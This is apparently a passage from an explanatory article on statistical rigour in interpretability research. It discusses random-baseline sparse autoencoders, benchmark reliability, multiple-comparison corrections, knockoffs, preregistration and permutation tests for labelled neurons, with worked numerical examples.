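The third test used latents to edit the model's knowledge. To move Paris to Japan, for example, the researchers copied selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other fact stays the same.

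| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, BatchTopK | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 for labels, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

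Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single baseline did this well on all three tests. The label and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder.

"Match" is also too strong a word for the experiments as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues trained each kind of SAE three times and made 30 comparisons between fully trained SAEs and baselines, covering two designs and three layers in the two language models. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing, and 20 on editing. Six of the ten editing comparisons without a significant difference used the soft-frozen decoder. With only three runs of each, though,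 a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

Some of the gaps are larger than they seem. The probe using five latents from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B was 90.0% accurate with the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 82.9% accurate with the best baseline, so it made about 70% more errors with the baseline.

Outside layer 12, the editing test is little help in judging what training achieved. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to move Paris but leave everything else intact. In layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.527. One of the frozen-decoder versions scored nearly as high, at 0.485, even though it had failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing results no better than guessing.

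### How much can a partly frozen SAE learn?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have found meaningful directions. They calculate that an arbitrary feature has less than a 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of being within reach of any latent's random starting direction.

The calculation concerns a latent that points exactly at the feature. A latent can learn a good deal about a feature without pointing exactly at it. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction a, and a feature has a direction f perpendicular to it. If both have length one, training can move the latent to

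w = 0.8a + 0.6f.

This new direction also has length one. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the random start, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the feature. Without training, even the closest of Gemma's 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. So 0.6 is far above chance, though it would not have counted as a close match in the test with 3,200 known features.

The effect of tightening the rule suggests that this freedom matters. The table again shows the BatchTopK SAE on layer 12, and the random directions were drawn the same way for every row.

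| Minimum similarity to random start | Possible similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores change little between 0.80 and 0.95. But when the directions can't move at all, the editing score drops to 0.56 and explained variance to 0.43. The small movements that the soft-frozen decoder allows therefore seem to account for much of its performance.

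Their other argument is based on how an SAE changes during training. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, and most of its directions had barely moved. They suggest that SAEs may do well mainly by making small adjustments to a random dictionary, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives a reason to track the directions for longer. In a small model trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the directions found by separate training runs kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 passes.

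The frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder, so its latents can learn to fire on French text even if the directions they add are random. The frozen-encoder baseline trains only the decoder, but a random encoder direction can still pick up some of the difference between French and English. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, the best one may detect French fairly well. If that latent also works on new text, it does detect French, even though chance determined which latent it would be.

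All of these SAEs also read the activations of a fully trained language model. Korznikov and colleagues found baseline latents for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" and for expressions about future deadlines. Those labels may be accurate, and the language model may well have learned the concepts. The baselines show that an SAE can score well without being fully trained, so a good score alone doesn't show that SAE training worked. The latents may still be meaningful, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

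### Testing the benchmarks with good and bad SAEs

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six benchmarks from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which David Chanin helped create. Chanin ran them on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and on two damaged versions of it. In one version, the decoder was shuffled, so each latent fired as before but added a direction belonging to another latent. In the other, all the weights were random, and a threshold kept the number of active latents about the same.

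| Benchmark | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, version with more datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Label score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted damage to a probe | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The last two benchmarks switch off latents and measure the effect on probes. The first trains a probe to recognise a profession from examples in which profession and gender always go together, then tests whether switching off the latents for gender removes the probe's gender bias. In the second, switching off the latents for one profession should damage the probe for that profession more than the probes for others.

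The random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six benchmarks. This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' results, because their baselines always trained at least part of the SAE, while Chanin's random SAE had no training beyond setting one threshold. The results also show how misleading a score can be without a baseline. On the standard probing test, where guessing gives about 0.5, the random SAE got roughly two-thirds of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score.

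Shuffling the decoder made no real difference to the probing or label scores, because these tests depend only on when latents fire, not on the directions they add. This helps explain why the frozen decoder did so well at probing. It also means neither test can provide evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. The editing test does use the directions, and its score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 after the shuffle.

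Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, to check whether better SAEs get better scores. The experiment included 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one, built from the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. On the spurious-correlation benchmark, 11 of the trained SAEs beat the perfect one. When the benchmark switched off 500 latents instead of the usual ten, the relationship reversed, and SAEs closer to the true features tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). Scores on the targeted-damage benchmark, at its usual setting, had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). Chanin recommends avoiding both benchmarks.

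Probing tracked the true features much better, with rank correlations of up to 0.87, but it distinguished poorly between good SAEs. On the simplest tasks, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 with a 16-latent probe, although the average similarity between their directions and the matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Labels and editing could not be tested this way because they require real language.

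The scores vary even when the same SAE is tested repeatedly. For probing with a single latent, Chanin calculates that two SAEs tested once each should differ by at least 0.035 before anyone concludes that one is better. Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.69 and 0.72, a gap of about 0.03. They averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but the difference still wasn't significant.

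Noise matters even more when researchers compare versions of the same design. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. On several benchmarks, including single-latent probing, a different variant scored best for each start. The most reliable benchmark was the version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of five, but even that did not separate such similar SAEs well.

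Comparing the effects of individual latents can separate learned directions from random ones more sharply. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from an image model, then separately removed its closest counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start. The two removals changed the output in nearly the same way for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. This never happened when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, which is unsurprising because a random direction is very unlikely to be close to a learned one in a space with so many dimensions. The match rate of 12% to 70% is more informative because it shows that some latents have effects that don't depend on a particular training run.

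## Correcting for the number of units and concepts searched

Even an SAE that clearly beats random baselines leaves a researcher with tens of thousands of latents to search. Suppose someone tests 32,768 latents for a link with positive film reviews and accepts every p-value below 0.05. If none of the latents has such a link, about

32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,638

of them will pass anyway. With 50 concepts instead of one, there are 1.6 million tests and about 82,000 false positives.

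### What happened to the salmon

The dead salmon is an example of the same problem on a smaller scale. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, searched 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a brain scan. For each voxel, they tested whether the signal changed while photographs were on the screen, compared with periods of rest. (The test did not compare one emotion with another, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the voxels as predictive of emotional situations.)

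Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. Chance alone should produce about eight at that threshold, but sixteen is unsurprising because neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so false positives come in groups. The sixteen remained even after the researchers ignored any group smaller than three voxels, a common precaution at the time.

Correcting for the number of voxels removed all of the activity, even with the permitted error rate relaxed from 5% to 25%.

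In a later journal version with the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-scan studies made such a correction. Between 60% and 75% of the studies in five journals in 2008 did, but only nine of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, and it grows quickly with the number of tests. With ten independent tests at the 0.05 threshold and no real effects, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. With 100 tests, it is above 0.99.

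The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at 0.05 or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 32,768 latents, the threshold becomes 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. The whole search should then produce at most 0.05 false positives on average, and the probability of at least one can't be higher than that average. Correcting for even a few tests can change a conclusion. In the Altaic study, correcting for ten comparisons removed the match between Korean and Japonic.

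This argument holds no matter how the tests depend on one another. But Bennett and colleagues note that the correction may be too strict for brain scans, because neighbouring voxels partly repeat the same information. SAE latents overlap too, since several may fire on the same vocabulary.

Avoiding even a single false positive may also be more than a researcher needs. A list of 200 latents with ten mistakes in it can still be useful. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of mistakes among the accepted results, and the usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, describe how it works. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a limit of

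(i / m) × q,

where m is the number of tests and q is the target FDR. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and accepts it together with all the smaller ones.

Here are ten p-values, with both error rates set at 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
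| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Neither |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

Six of the ten would pass without correction, five pass Benjamini–Hochberg, and two pass Bonferroni. If the fourth p-value had been 0.0205, just over its limit, it would still have passed Benjamini–Hochberg, because the fifth is within its own limit and the method also passes every smaller p-value.

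Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a trial of a drug for patients whose breast cancer had spread to their bones. The trial compared 18 outcomes and reported six as significant without any correction. Two of the six would have remained significant under the Bonferroni correction, and four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

Unlike Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg does make an assumption about dependence. Its guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they are positively dependent, which roughly means that a high result on one test never makes high results on the others less likely. SAE latents may not meet this condition, because two latents that compete to represent the same word can be negatively correlated. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure works under any kind of dependence if the researcher first divides q by

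1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This sum is about 2.9 for ten tests and 11 for 32,768. The extra protection makes the correction so strict that only the smallest p-value in the table would pass, one fewer than pass under Bonferroni.

The FDR also describes the whole list of accepted results, so whether one result passes depends on the other results tested. Suppose we add ten tests with p-values close to zero to the table. The p-value of 0.04 moves from sixth out of ten to sixteenth out of 20, and its limit rises to 0.04, so it now passes even though the evidence for that latent hasn't changed. A search that mixes obvious single-word latents with doubtful abstract ones could therefore meet a 5% target overall even if a much larger share of the accepted abstract ones were mistakes.

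### The maximum statistic

Bonferroni's tiny threshold causes a practical problem for permutation tests. With B shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a latent can pass only if

1 / (B + 1) ≤ 0.05 / 32,768 = 1 / 655,360.

That takes at least 655,359 shuffles per latent, and even then a latent passes only if no shuffle equals or exceeds its real result. With 1,000 shuffles, no latent can pass, however strong its association. Benjamini–Hochberg can work with 1,000 shuffles, but only if at least 655 latents reach the smallest possible p-value.

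*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes a different method, which brain researchers use to avoid the problem. To apply it to latents, a researcher shuffles the labels on the film reviews, calculates how strongly every latent correlates with the shuffled labels, and records only the largest of the 32,768 correlations. Doing this 999 times, for example, gives 999 maxima. The researcher then compares each latent's real correlation with these maxima instead of with that latent's own shuffled results. If only 5% of the maxima are above 0.15, every latent with a real correlation above 0.15 passes.

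The smallest possible p-value is now 0.001 however many latents there are, and it needs no further correction. The method controls the family-wise error rate because a false positive occurs somewhere in the set exactly when the largest chance result exceeds the threshold. *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that with any other reference distribution, some other voxel could always have a larger value, which the test would not have allowed for.

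As with Kessler's shuffled word lists, dependence between the tests is not a problem, because latents that fire together in the real data still fire together in every shuffle. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-scan statistics, shuffles complete images for the same reason. If all 32,768 latents were copies of one another, Bonferroni would still divide the significance level by 32,768. The threshold from shuffling would be no stricter than for a single test, because the maximum would be that one latent's correlation.

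When searching for 50 concepts at once, the researcher shuffles the labels among reviews, keeping each review's 50 labels together, and records the largest of the 1.6 million correlations.

The shuffled items must be interchangeable if the null hypothesis is true. Reviews by different people usually are, but tokens from the same review are not, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations. If each review has one label, the researcher should shuffle labels between reviews, not between tokens.

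Winkler and colleagues add that the test statistic should behave the same way for every test. If the statistic were the difference in average activation, a latent with activations in the hundreds would produce nearly every maximum and hide the other latents. Correlation removes these differences in scale but doesn't solve the problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in three passages out of 1,000 and a latent also fires on three, a single accidental overlap gives a correlation of 0.33. A few thousand rare latents would produce such overlaps in nearly every shuffle, and a common latent with a real correlation of 0.25 would fail the test.

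Another option is to convert each correlation into a p-value first and record the smallest p-value from each shuffle. Winkler and colleagues warn that this can make real effects much harder to detect, because permutation p-values are discrete. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In each shuffle, at least one of 32,768 latents will usually reach that minimum by chance, so even a perfectly correlated latent would not stand out.

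None of these corrections can fix a badly chosen null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats missing corrections and measuring something other than what the claim is about as separate kinds of failure.

### How knockoffs work

The methods so far test each latent separately. Suppose one latent fires on the word "awful" and another on exclamation marks. If people who write "awful" also use more exclamation marks, both latents will be correlated with negative reviews, and with enough data both correlations will remain significant after any correction. But once we know whether the "awful" latent fired, the exclamation-mark latent may add no information about the review.

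*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) argues that researchers usually want to know which variables add something beyond the others. With many variables, it is often unclear how to calculate a p-value for that. The paper's method controls the false discovery rate without p-values by giving each variable an artificial counterpart called a knockoff. The method can also be applied to latents.

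1. Generate a knockoff of every latent from the activations alone, without looking at the labels. Each knockoff has to be related to the other latents in the same way as the original is.
2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from the real latents and the knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, calculate W, the size of the classifier's weight on the latent minus the size of its weight on the knockoff.
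4. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and accept the latents with W of at least t.

If a latent adds nothing beyond the others, it is no more useful to the classifier than its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false.

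An ordinary shuffled copy would not work as a knockoff. Shuffling the exclamation-mark latent would break its link with the "awful" latent, and so its indirect association with negative reviews. The original would then score higher than its copy even though it adds no information beyond the "awful" latent. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) likewise say in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the knockoff of an irrelevant variable must depend on the relevant variables in the same way the original does.

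### Are 129 latents about sentiment?

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. The method needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation and tested them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a target FDR of 0.1, the method selected the 129 latents with W of at least 0.158.

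The rule allows this only if at most 11 latents had W of −0.158 or less, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 0.1. If none of the latents were associated with sentiment, the two groups should be about the same size. The imbalance of 129 to at most 11 is good evidence that many of these latents are associated with sentiment, provided that the knockoffs are adequate.

Some of Enkhbayar's other conclusions go too far, such as the claim that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives." The FDR is the average share of false positives over many repetitions of a study, so the share in any one repetition can be higher than 10%.

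Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25% of the latents encode sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 25% applies only to the 512 most active latents, which are less than 2% of the dictionary. The claim about the other 75% doesn't follow, because a latent can miss the threshold and still have an effect. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) object to the same inference in brain imaging, where researchers often hide everything below the threshold. In one of their examples, the standard picture shows activity on only one side of the brain, but the full results show a weaker response on the other side too. They recommend showing the weaker results in fainter colours. The equivalent for latents would be to publish W for all 512.

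A latent can also fail because another latent duplicates it. If two latents both fire on "awful", neither adds anything beyond the other, so both are irrelevant by the definition knockoffs use, even though each carries information about sentiment.

Enkhbayar's figures imply that 203 of the 383 unselected latents had a positive W, slightly more than half. Pure noise would give a similar number, but so would noise mixed with a couple of dozen weak associations. Enkhbayar describes the latents with the most negative values as misleading, but irrelevant latents should have negative values about half the time, and the method uses those negative values to estimate its errors.

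As further evidence, Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected latents was 5.40 times the average size of W among the rest, and that the gap between the groups was 1.79 standard deviations (Cohen's d). But Enkhbayar used W to define the groups. If we draw random numbers from a bell curve and put the largest quarter in one group, the same calculation gives a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations, larger than Enkhbayar's. The ratio of averages would be about 2, lower than the reported 5.40, but this ratio depends heavily on the shape of the distribution and has no standard threshold. Bennett and colleagues call this kind of mistake the non-independence error, and point out that correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix it.

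### Knockoffs of latents that are mostly zero

The FDR guarantee requires knockoffs that are statistically interchangeable with the original latents, which requires knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated that distribution with a Gaussian that has the same averages and correlations. He mentions this approximation in the paper's abstract, but in the list of contributions he claims FDR control "regardless of the underlying distribution".

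SAE latents are not close to Gaussian. One of the highest-scoring latents in the study, number 26,371, is active on only 5.2% of the sentences and zero on the rest, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero. The two are easy to tell apart without labels, so they are not interchangeable, and W may favour the original even when the latent is irrelevant.

Barber and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much such errors can raise the FDR, which depend on how badly the researcher has estimated the distribution of each variable given all the others. They cite simulations in which matching only averages and correlations failed to control the FDR because the real distribution produced extreme values more often than a bell curve does. Their bounds describe the worst case, so the real FDR in Enkhbayar's study could still be close to 0.1.

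A simulation could test whether the Gaussian knockoffs are adequate. The researcher would keep the real activations but invent labels that depend on, say, 30 chosen latents, then run the whole method and measure the share of selected latents that are not among the 30. If that share averaged well above 10% over many runs, the knockoffs would not be good enough.

As Enkhbayar acknowledges, even a correct selection would show only that the latents are associated with sentiment, not that the model uses them. A latent can be strongly associated with a concept and still have little effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents by association, using Benjamini–Hochberg, and then switched them off. When Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, switching off the top-ranked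 latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but they also found in four models that latents chosen by correlation had smaller effects on new prompts than latents chosen by their estimated effect on the output.

### Searches that nobody counts

A correction covers only the tests that the researcher counts. Suppose a researcher tries six layers, four sets of prompts and three thresholds for treating a latent as active, which makes 72 analyses. Even if each analysis is corrected for the number of latents, the real error rate is much higher than 0.05 if the researcher publishes only the best of the 72.

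The 72 analyses overlap, so they don't count as 72 separate chances. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use an effective number of independent analyses, which we can call k. If a single analysis has probability γ of looking convincing when there is nothing to find, then the best of them looks convincing with probability

1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ.

With their illustrative values, γ = 0.02 and k = 20, the probability rises from 2% to 33%.

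Researchers rarely know k, but they can often avoid estimating it. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the entire analysis, including the selection of the best result, on data where the effect is known to be absent. In this example, the researcher would repeatedly shuffle the labels, run all 72 analyses, and keep the best result. This extends the maximum statistic to cover the researcher's own choices.

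This correction works only for choices that a computer can repeat. Many choices are harder to reconstruct, especially decisions to discard examples. Suppose a label correctly predicts whether a latent is active on 14 out of 20 reviews, where guessing would be right half the time. The p-value is 0.058. The researcher then rereads the six failures and decides that two are sarcastic and shouldn't count. The label is now right on 14 out of 18, and the p-value is 0.015.

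The researcher may be right about the sarcasm, but nobody reread the 14 successes to check them for sarcasm too. Only one set of results appears in the paper, but the researcher would have excluded different reviews if different ones had failed. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. Bennett and colleagues describe a similar habit in brain imaging, where some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on how each one came out.

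Preregistration addresses this by fixing the choices in advance. The researcher publishes a plan that specifies the model, layers, latents, concepts, match criterion, null model, correction and rules for excluding examples. Psychologists adopted the practice after many published findings in their field turned out to be false positives, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests it for interpretability too.

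Preregistration offers less protection here than in a clinical trial, where the data don't exist when the researchers register their plan. Anyone can download an open model, look through its latents, and then register what they found as a prediction. Researchers can make this harder by committing to test the label on text that nobody has written yet, such as film reviews published in the month after registration.

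Preregistration can leave room for exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, and Bennett and colleagues accept a looser threshold for choosing what to test, as long as the test uses separate data. A researcher could search all 32,768 latents on half of the reviews, trying any layers and thresholds, and then register the 50 most promising latents for a test on the other half. The Bonferroni threshold for that test is 0.05/50 = 0.001, which takes only 999 shuffles to reach.

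## Applying the word-list test to labelled neurons and latents

A researcher with 50 labelled latents could test the labels one at a time, or test the whole list at once as Baxter and Manaster Ramer did with English and Hindi words. Interpretability has no established standard for testing a whole list. The procedure below adapts the linguists' test, replacing the English words with units and the Hindi words with labels.

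1. Fix the list of units, one label for each, and a rule for scoring how well any label fits any unit.
2. Collect passages that played no part in choosing the labels. Record how active each unit is on each passage, and have someone who can't see the activations judge which passages fit each label.
3. Score every unit against every label, including the labels of the other units.
4. Add up the scores of the claimed pairs. This sum is the test statistic.
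5. Shuffle the labels among the units, add up the scores of the new pairs, and repeat this 9,999 times, for example.
6. Count the pairings, including the claimed one, whose sum is at least as high as the claimed sum, and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value.

Scoring fifty labels against fifty latents produces 2,500 scores, but it takes little extra work. Once someone has judged which passages fit a label, a computer can score that label against every latent.

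### A four-unit example

Suppose a researcher has labelled four latents "bridges", "ships", "storms" and "floods". Each score in the table is the probability that the latent is more active on a random passage that fits the label than on a random passage that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance level.

| | Bridges | Ships | Storms | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
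| Latent 2 | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Latent 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | **0.70** | 0.66 |
| Latent 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.68 | **0.72** |

The claimed pairs are in bold, and their sum is

0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 3.12.

Four labels can go with four latents in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so we can list every pairing instead of shuffling. The claimed pairing has the highest sum of the 24, so p = 1/24 ≈ 0.042. The next highest sums are 3.04, from swapping "storms" and "floods", and 2.84. The average sum is 2.52.

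The smallest possible p-value is 1/24 with four units and 1/6 with three, so a test on three units can't reach the 0.05 threshold however well the labels fit.

### Labels that fit every unit

Suppose the researcher had labelled the first latent "long passages" instead. This label might score 0.85 on all four latents, because a long passage gives any latent more chances to fire. Although 0.85 looks like a good score on its own, the label can't change how the claimed pairing ranks, because every pairing uses each label exactly once and so all 24 sums include the same 0.85. If each of the four labels scored the same on every latent, all the sums would be equal and the p-value would be 1. A unit that scores equally high with every label can't change the ranking either.

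In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a closely related test on three models that accept both sound and text. They asked whether a model uses the same neurons for an angry voice as for the sentence "The speaker feels angry." For each label, they picked the 100 or 200 neurons that responded most distinctively to the recordings, and as many for the written descriptions. They measured the overlap between the two sets by intersection over union (IoU), then re-paired the labels in every possible way.

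Their test statistic was the average overlap for matching labels minus the average for mismatched ones. It ranks the pairings in the same order as the sum does, because the table's total never changes. For the four latents above, the difference is 0.78 − 0.58 = 0.20.

Lin and colleagues found that matching labels shared significantly more neurons in all nine combinations of model and task they could test. They couldn't test speaker gender this way, because two labels can be paired in only two ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5.

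They also ran an easier test, comparing the overlap with that of two random sets of neurons. Their results for animal sounds in one model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, show how misleading this comparison could be by itself. Recordings and descriptions of the same animal shared roughly 17 of their 100 neurons, while two random sets would nearly always share none. The p-value was at most 6 × 10⁻³⁰ for every animal. But mismatched pairs, such as a barking dog and a sentence about a cat, shared roughly 14, so most of the overlap did not depend on the particular animal. The re-pairing test gave a p-value of 0.0025, which is still significant but reflects the small difference between 17 and 14.

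### Near-duplicate labels

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), one neuron in an image classifier has the label "snowy mountain" and another has "snow, mountain". Swapping these labels would make almost no difference, but a re-pairing test would count the swap as a wrong pairing that scores well. If "storms" and "floods" had identical scores in the four-latent example, swapping them would also give the highest sum. The p-value would double to 2/24 ≈ 0.083 and no longer be significant.

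Duplicates can also make the evidence look too strong. Suppose ten latents fire on French and ten on computer code, and all 20 have the right label. There are 184,756 ways to assign ten "French" labels and ten "code" labels, and only one is right, so the p-value is about 0.000005. But if the ten French latents are near copies of one another, and so are the ten code latents, the list contains only two separate findings, and someone guessing which group was French would be right half the time.

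The remedy is to keep one latent from each group of near copies, as Baxter and Manaster Ramer did with "who" and "what". The researcher has to choose which one to keep before seeing the test scores.

### Testing a set and testing one label

A significant result applies to the list as a whole, just as the English–Hindi result didn't show which of the nine matching pairs were cognates. A few good labels can carry many bad ones. Suppose that two of ten labels are right and score 0.9 on their own latents, while every other score in the table is 0.5. A random pairing equals the claimed sum only if it puts both good labels on the right latents, which happens with probability

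1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90 ≈ 0.011.

The list passes, although eight of its ten labels are worthless.

A set of labels can also be significant when no single label is, as in the four-latent example. Each label there scores higher on its own latent than on the other three. If we test any one label alone, such as "bridges", its latent comes first out of four, so the p-value is 1/4.

To test one label, a researcher needs other latents and labels for comparison. For example, they could score the "bridges" latent against 999 labels from elsewhere in the dictionary, and score the "bridges" label on 999 other latents. Both comparisons are necessary because a label like "long passages" would beat most other labels on almost any latent, but wouldn't score higher on its own latent than on the rest. A researcher who tests 50 labels separately also has to correct for 50 tests.

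### TCAV and its successors

Most existing tests deal with one concept at a time. The best known is TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes help an image classifier recognise zebras, a researcher collects striped pictures and random ones, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, which gives a direction for "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the output for "zebra".

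Kim and colleagues pointed out that a random set of pictures would also produce a direction, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

Testing the scores from repeated runs against 0.5 is a weak safeguard, because the striped pictures stay the same in every run. The runs show how much the score depends on the comparison pictures, but not whether an arbitrary set of pictures would score as well as the striped ones. With 500 runs, even a tiny difference from 0.5 is statistically significant. For example, if the scores typically vary by 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 easily passes.

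*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) tested TCAV on pairs of concepts and classes that seemed irrelevant to each other, such as texture for great white sharks and colour for aprons. TCAV gave a significant result in every layer tested. The paper's own method shuffles which pictures belong to which concept and calculates new directions from the shuffled sets. It also takes a larger step in the concept's direction and measures the actual change in the output. After correction for multiple tests, this method gave no false positives.

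Both changes seem to have helped. Before any correction, the permutation test reduced the false positive rate for sharks and texture from 100% to 60% with TCAV's sensitivity measure, and from 93% to 13% with the new one. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows for certain whether the classifier ignores texture when it identifies a shark.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a later version of TCAV that improves the t-test by comparing the concept's scores with scores for directions that separate one random set of pictures from another.

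*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with the TCAV score itself. If a concept has no real influence, a step in its direction barely changes the output, but TCAV still counts each change as positive or negative. More pictures make the direction more stable but don't make these signs reliable, so the score can vary a lot between repeated analyses. The paper replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual scale, on which a change close to zero counts as about half.

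### INVERT and the search for the best label

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that searches for the label that best fits a given neuron. INVERT scores each label by the same probability as in the four-latent example, and the Mann–Whitney U test turns that score into a p-value. For one neuron in an image model, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels that INVERT chose all had p-values below 0.005.

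That comparison favours INVERT's labels, because the method picked them for their high scores. It searched 1,000 picture categories, 473 broader ones, and combinations of them. If a neuron had no connection with any of the 1,473 single categories, about seven of them would still have p-values below 0.005 by chance. The test is valid for a label chosen in advance, but not for one chosen by searching the same pictures.

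A poor fit can also have a small p-value. With the 50,000 pictures Bykov and colleagues used, a score of 0.51 for a category covering 5,000 of them is significant at the 0.05 level, although it is barely better than guessing.

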